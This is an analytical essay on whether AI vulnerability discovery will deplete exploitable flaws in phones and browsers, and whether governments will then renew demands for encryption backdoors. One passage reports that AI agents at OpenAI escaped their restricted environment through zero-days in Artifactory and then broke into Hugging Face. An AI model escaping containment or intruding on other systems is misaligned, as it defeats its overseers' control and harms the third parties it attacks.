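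Google got these results without rewriting most of Android's old code. Once developers stopped adding new memory errors, ordinary bug fixes reduced the number of old ones, as the pool model predicts, but this took six years. Apple, Google and Microsoft still have vast amounts of C and C++ in their products, and replacing most of it by August 2028 would be a huge and risky project, even with AI to help translate it.

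### Hardware that makes flaws useless

Makers can also leave a flaw in place and stop attackers from exploiting it. Apple introduced a defence of this kind, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The processor gives each small block of memory a hidden tag, and a program can use the block only if it has the matching tag. When a memory error sends the program to a neighbouring block, or to one it has already freed, the tags should differ, and the phone stops the program before the attacker gets any further.

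Apple's own hackers tried to make exploit chains from the previous three years work against the new protection. Apple reported that they could not rebuild any of them, even by swapping in other flaws. Apple has an obvious interest in that result, but the test was demanding because real attackers had used some of these chains. In the pool model, such a defence would reduce the number of exploitable flaws at once, without anyone having to find them.

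Only new phones have the necessary chip, so many people will still be carrying phones without it in August 2028. The protection also does nothing about mistakes in a program's logic, which accounted for 67 of the flaws in Ablon's collection of 207 exploits.

Past defences have mostly changed what attackers do. Ablon's data shows that after software makers introduced new protections in about 2007, exploit developers moved from stack overflows to heap overflows, another kind of memory error. They kept finding ways in but had to do more work. A speaker on Security Cryptography Whatever argued that browser security now depends more on such defences, which can force an attacker to chain five or ten flaws together, than on running out of flaws. By the formula above, a chain of six lasts half as long as a chain of three.

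### Are repeated scans finding less?

The clearest test of whether AI is reducing the number of exploitable flaws left in software would be to scan the same program every few months with the same model and budget. The public results are much harder to interpret because the models, budgets and code have all been changing at the same time.

Some small, carefully written programs seem close to running out of exploitable flaws. According to a speaker on Security Cryptography Whatever, AI models found no serious memory errors in BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, but found many in other programs of the same type. The search of curl with Mythos had a similar result. These results show that a useful program written in C can reach a point where the best available models find almost nothing serious. But both programs are tiny compared with a browser or a phone's operating system, and far fewer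 people add code to them.

Results from large programs either suggest that flaws are not running out or are inconclusive so far. Mythos found far more flaws in Firefox than the earlier model had, so the first search had not come close to finding them all. Chrome's July release fixed fewer flaws than the average of its two June releases, but a single drop could easily be chance.

Nobody knows how many flaws Chrome has left. One speaker on the podcast guessed that it has one serious flaw per thousand lines, or 20,000 in its 20 million lines. He thought AI would take three to ten years to find them at ten a day. Shi and colleagues' data gives a much lower figure. Between 2011 and 2020, each million lines of Firefox contained on average about 46 flaws that people later found. At that density, Chrome would have about 900.

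The lower figure is almost certainly too low, since Google fixed more than 1,400 flaws in Chrome in June and July alone. If the true number is a few thousand, Google may already have fixed a large share of them. If it is 20,000, fixing them all at July's pace of about 370 a month would take four and a half years, even if developers added no new ones.

Software that attracts less attention still has serious flaws for AI to find. In a later post, Green describes how AI agents inside OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment by late May 2026, using a chain of zero-days in Artifactory, a program that companies use to store software packages. They later used two more zero-days to break into the AI company Hugging Face. Programs like these matter less to police than iPhones do, but intelligence agencies also break into company networks. According to RAND, flaws in the software that runs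 such networks have historically lasted about three years, longer than flaws in other categories of software.

New kinds of attack can also suddenly make more flaws exploitable. When researchers first published methods for exploiting stack overflows, much software that had seemed safe turned out to be vulnerable, although its code had not changed. The same happened with SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a website's database. One speaker on the podcast suspected that AI would lead to more discoveries of this kind, because it lets many more people try out ideas that only a small elite had time for. Another replied that the models had so far mostly found familiar kinds of flaws in familiar places.

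### What would the two-year forecast require?

Green did not say how few flaws would count as running out. If running out means a fall of 95%, the example program would have to go from 1,000 exploitable flaws to 50 in two years. In the model, developers who fix less than about 78% of the pool each year will miss that target even if they never introduce another flaw. If they fix 90% a year, they can introduce only about 36 new flaws a year, instead of 100, and still meet it. Before AI, even Chromium's developers probably fixed no more than about 39% a year.

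Such a change is possible for Chrome or iOS, because Google and Apple have the money and control their own updates, and Apple's memory tags could make many of the remaining flaws useless. It is much harder to believe for the open-source software that these companies and everyone else depend on, because many maintainers can't keep up with the bug reports they already receive. The models would also have to get good at finding the subtle flaws that agencies are most likely to hold, and researchers would have to go two years without discovering a major new kind of attack.

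But agencies could lose dependable access long before the pool was 95% empty. Suppose a three-link chain lasts just under seven months on average. If its owner needs two months to replace a broken link, the chain will work about 77% of the time. If flaws become so scarce that a replacement takes a year, it will work only about 36% of the time. An intelligence agency watching one target for years might tolerate that, but a detective with a warrant that expires in 30 days often could not.

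## Why do some experts doubt that governments will lose access?

Exploit developers disagree about Green's forecast. Three people who still develop exploits, and one who used to, expect AI to speed up only the discovery of easy flaws. They think the complex flaws, which governments pay most for, will survive. Luna Tong, who has worked for two companies known for selling exploits to governments, shares Green's view, according to Begeek. An unnamed researcher with more than ten years in the trade also fears that AI will eventually favour defenders and leave human researchers with less to do.

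Exploit sellers benefit when customers believe the supply will last, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of their confidence, though they also know better than most outsiders how hard a modern phone is to break into. The unnamed researcher's fear counts for more because it goes against his or her own interest. Two other researchers, who look for flaws for zero-day companies, told reporters that AI worries them less than the protections built into new devices. That offers governments little reassurance, since an exploit chain fails whether a chip blocks it or a patch removes the flaw.

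### Flaws that nobody reports

Hamid Kashfi founded the security company DarkCell and works for XBOW, which builds AI systems that test software by attacking it. He estimates that for every flaw AI finds and reports, there are probably 20 that it doesn't. As Begeek quotes him, it is unclear whether AI has already found those 20. If it hasn't, software makers have heard about fewer than 5% of the flaws, and two years looks like very little time to find the rest.

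Some flaws that AI has found are unreported only because of a backlog. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged about 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had received about 5,000 reports. Most of the rest were waiting for a person to check them, and some will turn out to be false alarms. Flaws that a criminal or a spyware company has found are a bigger problem, because the finder doesn't intend to report them.

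But if one AI model can find a flaw, others probably can too. Apple and Google can run the same models on their own code, with larger budgets than most attackers have, so they may find a flaw even if whoever found it first keeps it secret. Kashfi's ratio is only a rough guess, and it is a stronger objection for software whose makers aren't searching hard for flaws.

### Slow patches and careless code

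Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thinks attackers have the advantage today. AI finds flaws for them and creates new ones through "vibe coding", in which people have a model write a program and use it without reading the code closely. She adds that finding more flaws doesn't make anyone patch them faster. She doesn't sell exploits, and her employer campaigns against backdoors. She still expects governments to ask for exceptional access again.

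Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, three prominent figures in American cybersecurity, had made a similar point about patching in March. They said in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, and Microsoft's backlog soon supported their claim.

Galperin is right about most software, but Green's forecast covers only well-maintained products. The industry's average patching speed is a poor guide to how quickly iPhones are patched, because Apple writes the operating system and sends the updates itself. Patching delays would undermine Green's forecast only if they affected the programs that protect phones.

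The worry about AI-written code depends on how many of the new flaws a company catches before release. Suppose its developers used to release 100 new flaws a year, and AI now lets them write three times as much code of the same quality. Their scanners must catch two-thirds of the new flaws to keep the number released at 100. In the earlier example, flaws could run out within two years only if no more than 36 new ones were released each year. To meet that limit, the scanners must catch 88%. If AI-written code has more flaws per line than the old code, they must catch an even larger share.

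This is a serious problem for a start-up that releases a new app every month, but a much smaller one for the code that phone hackers usually attack. To take over a phone, an intruder needs flaws in its platform, meaning the operating system and the software that comes with it, such as the browser and the built-in messaging program. Platform code changes more slowly than app code, and Apple and Google can review each change strictly and put more effort into repairs than into new features. A flaw in a badly written parking app normally gives an intruder only what that app can reach, because the phone isolates apps from each other.

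Agencies could instead look for flaws in messaging apps, which hold the conversations they want. But people have most of their private conversations in a handful of apps, and the owners of WhatsApp and Signal have strong reasons to protect theirs.

The platform is also less uniform than it sounds, especially on Android. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) examined attacks from 2025 in which intruders escaped a browser's sandbox. The attackers went through the operating system or the hardware underneath, and none used a general flaw in the sandbox itself. Their targets included the software that runs two common families of graphics chips, Qualcomm's Adreno and Arm's Mali. Google doesn't write all of that code, and a fix may have to pass from the chip company to the phone's manufacturer before it reaches the owner. Galperin's point about slow patching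 therefore applies to many Android phones even if Google does everything right.

### Attackers have the same models

Kashfi's employer, XBOW, has shown what attackers can do with AI. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build an attack in six days. The attack combined three Chrome flaws to run code on a Windows computer. Google has since fixed all three, so the story also illustrates Green's argument.

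The cost of finding a flaw is falling quickly. The security company Xint asked seven generally available models to find a real critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in their training data. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, cost $43 to find in July, and cost about $4 in September, when one model needed only 13 minutes. An earlier model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. Xint sells AI scanning, and it tested only one flaw, which it already knew was there. An attacker searching for unknown flaws would also have to pay for many failed searches.

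AI also lets more companies compete in the spyware business. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects AI tools to help at every stage of making an exploit, so that a moderately funded company could do work that once required rare talent. It notes that NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days and moved from one to the next as software companies patched them. If keeping spare zero-days becomes cheaper, spyware sellers can survive faster patching.

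However, Google can also find a flaw for $4, so such a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for long. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) of Margin Research, a New York firm that does offensive security research, calls an exploit for such a flaw a "half-day". It is still technically a zero-day, but AI models search the affected software so heavily that a buyer must assume the exploit will not last long.

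The government customer takes on most of this risk. D'Antoine explains that buyers usually can't inspect an exploit before paying for it. They now also have to worry that they already own the same exploit, that a rival does, or that a patch will arrive soon after the sale. If the seller used another company's AI model to find the flaw, that company might also have learned about it.

Open-weight models avoid this last risk, because the seller can run them privately. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that small open models, especially in groups, are already as good as those of the leading companies. But in the July and October measurements, open models were still some months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity. During that lag, a software maker can search for flaws with a better model than an attacker who insists on secrecy can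 use.

Attackers need only one working exploit chain, while the software's maker has to break every one. AI doesn't remove this advantage, but a maker can search its own source code before release, whereas an attacker often has to start from the finished program.

### Software that gets less attention

Models may also be worse at finding flaws in unusual or very old software. D'Antoine says many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models to find flaws. She expects the most popular software and hardware to be the main training targets. If she is right, the models will be best at finding flaws in iPhones, Chrome and Windows, and an agency will have a better chance of keeping a flaw secret if it is in an industrial controller or a little-known email server.

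Most of the published successes come from popular programs whose source code the model could read. But models can also find flaws in old code, such as the 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, and in obscure products. OpenAI's own agents found zero-days in Artifactory, which few people outside software companies have heard of. Old or obscure software will stay easy to hack, probably more because it is neglected than because models are too weak. Somebody has to pay for the search, write a patch and get customers to install it, and there may be nobody to do this for a discontinued product.

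This objection is convincing for many computer systems, but not for a new iPhone that police need to get into.

### How long will the gold rush last?

Tong describes the present as a temporary gold rush for flaws, which reconciles much of what the two sides say. While the old flaws last, AI helps attackers and defenders find them faster, so exploits could be plentiful in 2026 and scarce a few years later. The sceptics' evidence that attackers are doing well today therefore doesn't refute Green.

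Green would be wrong if the discovery of flaws never slowed, either because new code kept adding them or because the models couldn't find the complex ones. The four sceptical exploit developers expect the complex flaws to remain beyond the models. The models' recent record makes this a risky assumption, because a flaw that was too hard for them in May was cheap to find by September. But that was a single flaw, and nobody can test a model on flaws that no one has found.

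Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thinks phones and laptops without flaws are still a long way off. According to Begeek, she expects no real turning point until after the next US presidential election, in November 2028. Green's two years end in August 2028, so the change she expects could come only a few months after that, or much later.

### Are exploits getting more expensive?

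If governments were running out of exploits, prices should rise. Brokers' public offers rose steeply before the current wave of AI discoveries. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a chain of phone exploits in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The 2024 maximum was for a chain that an attacker could deliver by text message without the target clicking anything.

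Prices seem to have levelled off since then. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares brokers' public price lists as of early 2026. These are some of Crowdfense's offers:

| Target | Listed price |
|---|---:|
| iPhone, without a click | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, without a click | $5 million |
| Safari on a phone, with one click | $2.5–3.5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
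| Windows, without a click | $1 million |
| Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog found the same top offers for iPhones and Android phones in about May 2026, only a month or so after Anthropic announced Mythos. That was too early for Mythos to have had much effect on a price list.

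Even an up-to-date price list would be hard to interpret, because a higher price can mean that exploits are scarcer or that more governments want them. Britain's estimate that about 100 countries have spyware or similar tools suggests strong demand. Sellers may also charge more because new protections require longer exploit chains, which take more work to build.

Phone makers also bid for exploits so they can fix the flaws. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million for an exploit chain comparable to the best commercial spyware, and bonuses can more than double that, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025). A researcher who can legally earn over $4 million from Apple will want more from a broker. But the makers' budgets are modest for this market. Google paid about $17 million in such rewards in all of 2025, according to ForkLog, which would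 buy only two of the most expensive iPhone chains on Crowdfense's list.

Price lists are also advertising, and they don't show what buyers actually pay. When Crowdfense still listed a maximum of $3 million, the Russian broker Operation Zero was offering $20 million. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said his rivals were probably paying more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them, SecurityWeek reported.

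Falling prices would be just as ambiguous. They could mean that AI has made exploits cheap to produce, which would help agencies, or that buyers won't pay much for exploits that won't last. D'Antoine thinks the market for half-days could swing quickly between surplus and shortage. Half-days could also become cheap while flaws that the models can't find become more expensive.

A better measure would be the price of a month's access. In the earlier example, a chain of three flaws lasted about five and a half years at the old rate of discovery, but would last under seven months if AI made discovery ten times faster. A $7 million chain would then cost just over $1 million a month instead of about $105,000, even though its list price hadn't changed. A large intelligence agency could pay that for an important target, but hardly any police force could.

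### Are attackers using fewer zero-days?

Google counts the zero-days that attackers are known to have used each year. Charrier and colleagues report 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. On mobile devices the numbers were 17, 9 and 15. Neither series shows a steady decline, but both end before Mythos existed. Google usually publishes its count the following spring, so the figure for 2026, when large-scale AI bug hunting began, should appear in 2027. The figure for 2027, the first full year of such bug hunting, should appear in 2028.

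The first count of zero-day vulnerabilities exploited in a given year is usually too low, because investigators keep finding older attacks. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, counted 97 for that year, and the figure is now 100. Google's first count for 2024 was 75, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), and it later rose to 78. A small fall in the 2026 count might therefore disappear within a year or two.

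More zero-days don't necessarily mean more successful attacks, either. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the 2025 rise in mobile zero-days to attack chains that needed three or more flaws, with each flaw counted separately. Researchers also recovered more complete chains that year, whereas they had sometimes found only one flaw from a chain in the past. Better phone security can raise the count, because attackers need more flaws to get the same access.

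Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days detected in 2025, a record low. Google's researchers take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Because the count leaves out exploits that nobody catches, a fall could mean that governments have lost access or that they have learned to use it more carefully.

Commercial spyware suppliers were evidently still finding ways to hack software at the end of 2025. Google could link 42 of that year's zero-days to particular kinds of attackers, and spyware companies or their customers had definitely or probably used 18 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. For the first time, that was more than traditional state espionage groups had used.

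Pegasus infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement in December 2025 and again in January 2026, both times through iMessage and without the owner clicking anything, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026). In September 2026, Apple fixed a zero-day in CoreGraphics, the part of its software that draws images. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* that Meta's security team found the flaw and that attackers may already have used it against selected people.

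The September case came five months after Mythos, so the first wave of AI repairs had not closed every way into Apple's devices. But the attack could have happened well before the patch. The attackers also lost this exploit when it was discovered, and one discovery doesn't show how many others they had left.

### What do the sellers say?

Companies that sell tools for getting into phones rarely discuss how well they work, except in advertising. On 1 October 2025, Magnet Forensics, which makes GrayKey, announced that its tools supported iOS 26, about two weeks after Apple released it. This suggests that a major update didn't shut the company out for long. But "support" can mean anything from copying an unlocked phone to guessing the passcode of a locked one, a difference that matters a great deal to police. The leaked Cellebrite document was also a sales pitch, for a method that was supposed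 to survive Apple's updates better.

Magnet sounded much less confident in court when it sued Mario Del Gaudio and the Spanish company Paradigm Shift in July 2026. Del Gaudio had developed iPhone exploits for Magnet from November 2023 to November 2024 and later joined Paradigm Shift. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that Magnet and Paradigm Shift both develop zero-day tools for government customers such as police. The dispute concerned usbliter8, the "unpatchable" exploit that a judge ordered offline that month. It attacks the A12 and A13 chips, which Apple first used in its 2018 and 2019 iPhones.

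According to the complaint, which 9to5Mac quotes, Del Gaudio had worked on one of Magnet's most sensitive capabilities, known internally as "MSG". Paradigm Shift published a detailed description of usbliter8 on 18 June. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) reports Magnet's complaint that the description had drawn Apple's attention to the flaw and might lead to a fix, which would make the tool much less valuable to Magnet's customers. Magnet has more than 6,000 public and private customers in about 100 countries.

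This is one of the few public admissions by such a company that it could lose a way into phones. It is also a claim for damages, so Magnet had a reason to exaggerate the harm, just as it has a reason to exaggerate its abilities in advertising. Apple can't rewrite code that is permanently in the chip, though it may be able to make the flaw harder to exploit. The alleged cause was a former contractor, not an AI model. The case shows how much a seller can depend on a single flaw, but it isn't evidence that flaws are running out.

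Agencies' own statements have a similar weakness. Agencies have a reason to say they are losing access when they want new powers, and to keep quiet about any secret way in they still have. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI unit leading the search sincerely believed there was no way into the phone, while another unit's supplier had nearly finished developing one.

### Which targets would become hard to hack first?

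Remote access to a new, fully updated iPhone is the most likely to become scarce first. Apple controls the chip, the operating system and the updates, and its newest phones have the memory tags that stopped all the older exploit chains Apple tested. Exploits for this kind of access are already the most expensive on Crowdfense's list. Access to Google's Pixel phones could become scarce next, and so could access to Chrome on a computer that restarts often enough to install its updates.

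Other Android phones will probably take longer to become harder to hack, because their owners depend on chip companies and manufacturers as well as Google for updates. Phones that no longer receive updates may not become harder to hack at all. The same goes for the iPhones with A12 and A13 chips, at least once police have seized them.

Network equipment and business software are also likely to stay hackable for years. They accounted for a record 43 of the 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because many routers and firewalls can't run the security software that would detect an intruder. TrendAI, which buys flaws to report them to makers, considers exploits for this equipment badly underpriced for the access they give. An intelligence agency can buy one for $100,000 and afford to lose it.

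This kind of access is a poor substitute for hacking a phone. An intelligence agency could use it to get into a foreign ministry's network and read the email stored there. But a detective who breaks into a suspect's home router would see only encrypted messages passing through it, and would still have to get into the phone to read them.

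## Would governments go back to demanding backdoors?

Green expects governments to demand backdoors again if they can no longer hack well-maintained phones, because he thinks the supply of hacking tools eased the pressure over the past decade. If he is right, governments that can hack easily should ask for less than those that can't, and any government should ask for less once its tools improve. Neither pattern has held consistently since 2016.

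### The United States

The San Bernardino case fits Green's account, because the FBI dropped its legal action against Apple once it could hack the phone. A similar case four years later fits it badly. In December 2019 a Saudi air force officer training at Pensacola, Florida, shot and killed three American sailors and left behind two locked iPhones. The attorney general, William Barr, publicly demanded Apple's help. In May 2020 he announced that the FBI had got into the phones without it, but he still called for a new law. In June three Republican senators introduced the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which would have required companies to decrypt data for investigators with a warrant, but Congress never voted on it.

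By then police departments across the country were buying GrayKey, so hacking had not failed when Barr asked for a law. Green could reply that it still didn't work well enough. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, complained that the bureau had spent months on the Pensacola phones and that its technique was of limited use on others. If that reply is right, a hacking tool lowers the demand for backdoors only if it works quickly on most phones.

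The issue did quiet down afterwards, but not necessarily because of hacking tools. A new administration also took office in January 2021. In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks, and that December federal officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a company can still undo under a court order, so the bureau evidently still wanted what Comey had wanted in 2014.

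State officials also kept trying to restrict encryption. In February 2024 Nevada asked a court to stop Meta from giving children end-to-end encryption on Messenger, but the judge refused. The speaker in a keynote published by Signal, the encrypted messaging service, called the motion the most direct attack on encryption in the United States since San Bernardino.

### Britain's secret orders to Apple

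Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to keep or build the ability to help with investigations. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

In February 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had served Apple with a secret technical capability notice. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what people store in iCloud, including phone backups and photos. Apple normally holds the keys to this data and can hand the data over, but when the setting is on, only the user's devices hold the keys. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain that month. It appears to have complied with the notice by doing so, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption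 notice*. New users in Britain could not turn the setting on as of 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), but Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

The US government took Apple's side at first. President Trump compared the order to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Two senior British officials told the paper that the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw it.

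The second order reportedly covers only British users. If so, the Americans had objected mainly to a foreign government reading Americans' data, so their objection is poor evidence of what an American government would itself ask of Apple.

Apple's first legal challenge ended because of what the judges called a "change of circumstances", and the company brought a second in July 2026. The government argued that even confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal disagreed and confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this.

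The judges kept the notice's contents secret and have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. They are likely to consider that question in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the privacy features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with people's rights more than its purpose requires.

British agencies already had plenty of legal authority to hack when the government gave Apple the first notice. Judges had approved about 3,000 hacking warrants in 2024. The government wanted Apple's help as well, probably because agents have to hack devices one at a time and may fail, while Apple can copy the contents of any account named in a warrant, as long as it holds the keys.

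The British case does support a broader version of Green's idea. Officials seem to push hardest when they lose access they are used to having, as agencies would if they could no longer hack phones. Until Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection at the end of 2022, it could give British investigators the contents of almost any iCloud account. The new setting let users remove that access, and the notice came afterwards. After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had been helping for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". For accounts that already use the setting, however, Apple would have to do more than maintain an ability, because it would need to get back keys it no longer holds.

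The secrecy also makes it hard to compare countries. Shortly before the September hearing, two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. If Apple faced such restrictions, smaller companies may have received notices that the public has never heard about, and government demand for backdoors may be stronger than it appears.

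### The European Union

The EU has so far put more effort into tools than into demanding backdoors. The European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement*, dated 24 June 2025, covers data retention, interception, forensics, decryption, technical standards and AI for the police. The Commission justified it by saying that about 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence. It promised EU money for forensic tools and a separate "technology roadmap" on encryption in 2026, to look for ways to give police access to encrypted data without harming cybersecurity or fundamental rights. It also plans to equip Europol, the EU's police agency, with "next-generation decryption capabilities" from 2030, according to eucrim's *Commission Roadmap on Access to Data for Law Enforcement Purposes*.

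Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, pointed out that the Commission gave no sign of proposing a law that would force companies to break encryption. This resembles Green's account of the United States, where agencies bought tools instead of getting a mandate, and it is vulnerable to the same shortage of software flaws. Forensic tools for locked phones usually need flaws, and "decryption" may need them too, since nobody expects Europol to break well-designed encryption by calculation alone. If Green's forecast came true in August 2028, Europol's new equipment would arrive more than a year too late for many of the flaws it might have used. The Commission would then have to accept the loss or ask the companies for access.

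Critics don't trust the Commission to stop at tools. EFF and more than 80 other organisations, companies and experts wrote that no method of lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security and privacy. A commentator at CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, sympathised with the police but thought some of the proposals "run headlong into the core principles" of cybersecurity. Robin Wilton of the Internet Society, a non-profit group, was also worried about the tools, warning that the plan could encourage agencies to hoard exploits, according to *EU Plans Lawful Access to Encrypted Data by 2030* (Jain, 2025).

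The encryption roadmap was due by mid-2026. In April, the European Commission still described it on its website as future work.

The EU has a second, older dispute over scanning private messages for images of child abuse. A temporary law allows companies to do this voluntarily. In July 2026 the European Parliament moved to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats from the law, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). Two weeks later the EU extended the law until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Scanning everyone's messages differs from opening one suspect's messages with a warrant, but in both cases officials want a company to get around its own encryption.

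Germany fits least well with the theory that governments demand backdoors when they can't hack enough. Its courts authorise police to hack only about a hundred devices a year, far fewer than in Britain even allowing for the different ways the two countries count. If the theory were right, German ministers should be among the most insistent in Europe, but in October 2025 the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, opposed a plan for compulsory scanning and said that scanning chats without suspicion was taboo in a state under the rule of law. A country's constitution and its memory of past surveillance may affect what officials ask for more than the supply of exploits does.

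### Canada

In June 2025 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-2, a border-security bill that also dealt with police access to data. It would have let ministers order communications companies to build and maintain the technical means of giving investigators access. A company could refuse if obeying would create a "systemic vulnerability". Whether that exception would rule out backdoors depends on what counts as systemic. An official could argue that a weakness in one customer's account is not systemic, but an engineer could answer that any way of opening one account could be used to open all the others.

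The access powers met so much opposition that in October 2025 the government moved other parts of the bill into a new one so that Parliament could pass them first. As in Britain, officials had asked for the access powers while hacking tools were widely available.

On 30 November 2026, the same government announced that it had spent several weeks dealing with attackers who were using AI tools against its networks (Wright, 2026, *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets*). It warned that it might take public websites offline while it installed patches. Officials who defend government networks want companies to fix flaws as fast as possible, so they could side with the companies if the police asked for a backdoor. Green's forecast leaves out this division within governments.

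### Does scarcity matter to governments that always want access?

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks authoritarian governments always want exceptional access. If she is right, their demands don't depend on how many exploits they can buy. Russia's intelligence services, for example, include some of the world's most capable hackers, yet in 2017 they ordered the messaging company Telegram to hand over its encryption keys. The government blocked the service in 2018 after Telegram refused.

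Green is mainly worried about democracies, where officials have to persuade legislators and judges. Like Green, Galperin and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security expect the demand for exceptional access to return there. Moussouris thinks the pressure will rise again once finding a flaw becomes much harder. Both disagree with Green about when this might happen.

Paolo Stagno, who works for the exploit broker Crowdfense, told reporters that no state will give up surveillance and described hacking with exploits as the most democratic system available today, according to Begeek. There is a reasonable argument behind this. Hacking harms fewer people than a backdoor, as Bellovin and colleagues argued, and the cost of exploits makes agencies choose their targets.

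But Stagno's firm makes its money from exploits and is based in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Hacking may do less damage than a mandate, but that does not make it democratic. Voters rarely learn which spyware their government has bought, and governments have used spyware against journalists and opposition politicians.

Opponents of backdoors have relied on the same comparison. The legal scholar Carlos Liguori notes that lawful hacking is one of the alternatives they suggest most often. They could no longer offer it if software flaws became scarce.

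### What do officials say about AI?

Britain's two notices, the EU's roadmap and Canada's bill all date from 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they can't be responses to the wave of AI patching. The British government's statement of November 2026 came after Mythos, but it gave terrorists, child abusers and organised crime as the reasons for the notice, and did not mention AI or patching.

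In public discussions of AI and hacking, officials have often worried about being hacked. In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the year's shocks, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires.

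This is to be expected while AI is still finding flaws faster than companies can fix them. An agency that started to lose access would also have reasons to keep quiet about the cause. Explaining it publicly would mean admitting how much the agency relied on exploits and complaining that citizens' phones had become safer. Officials could instead demand the same powers using their existing arguments about terrorism and child abuse. The lack of a public complaint about AI patching is therefore only weak evidence against Green's political forecast, though such a complaint would be strong evidence for it.

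### What could investigators do instead?

Officials would have a weaker case for backdoors if other methods could replace hacking. In *Encryption Workarounds* (2018), Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Orin Kerr listed six ways to get around encryption. The first three obtain the key, and the others avoid the need for it. The table adds how well each would work if software flaws became scarce, and whether it lets police read messages as suspects send them.

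| Method | Example | Works without new flaws? | Gives live messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the key | A passcode on a piece of paper | Yes | Rarely |
| Guess the key | Trying every four-digit code | Often not | No |
| Compel the key | A court orders the owner to unlock the phone | Yes | No |
| Exploit a flaw | Spyware | No | Yes |
| Read the data while the device is in use | Seizing an unlocked laptop | Yes, in person | Sometimes |
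| Find another copy | A cloud backup, or the recipient's phone | Yes | Rarely |

A shortage of flaws would affect more than the fourth method. Guessing a passcode usually requires an exploit too, as it did in the San Bernardino case. Remotely reading data on a device in use also requires one.

That method can work very well when done in person. In 2013 FBI agents followed Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, into a San Francisco library. Two of them staged a quarrel behind him, and when he turned to look, another took his laptop while he was still logged in. Such an operation takes a team of agents who already know who the suspect is and where he will be, so police can't do it for every drug case.

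Compelling a suspect to unlock a phone is cheaper, but its legal status varies. In Britain, refusing a formal demand for a key is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, but courts disagree about whether that covers passcodes or fingerprints. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that police could make a suspect press his thumb to his phone, and another ruled against the police in a similar case in January 2025. Forcing suspects to unlock their phones also reveals to them that the police are investigating them.

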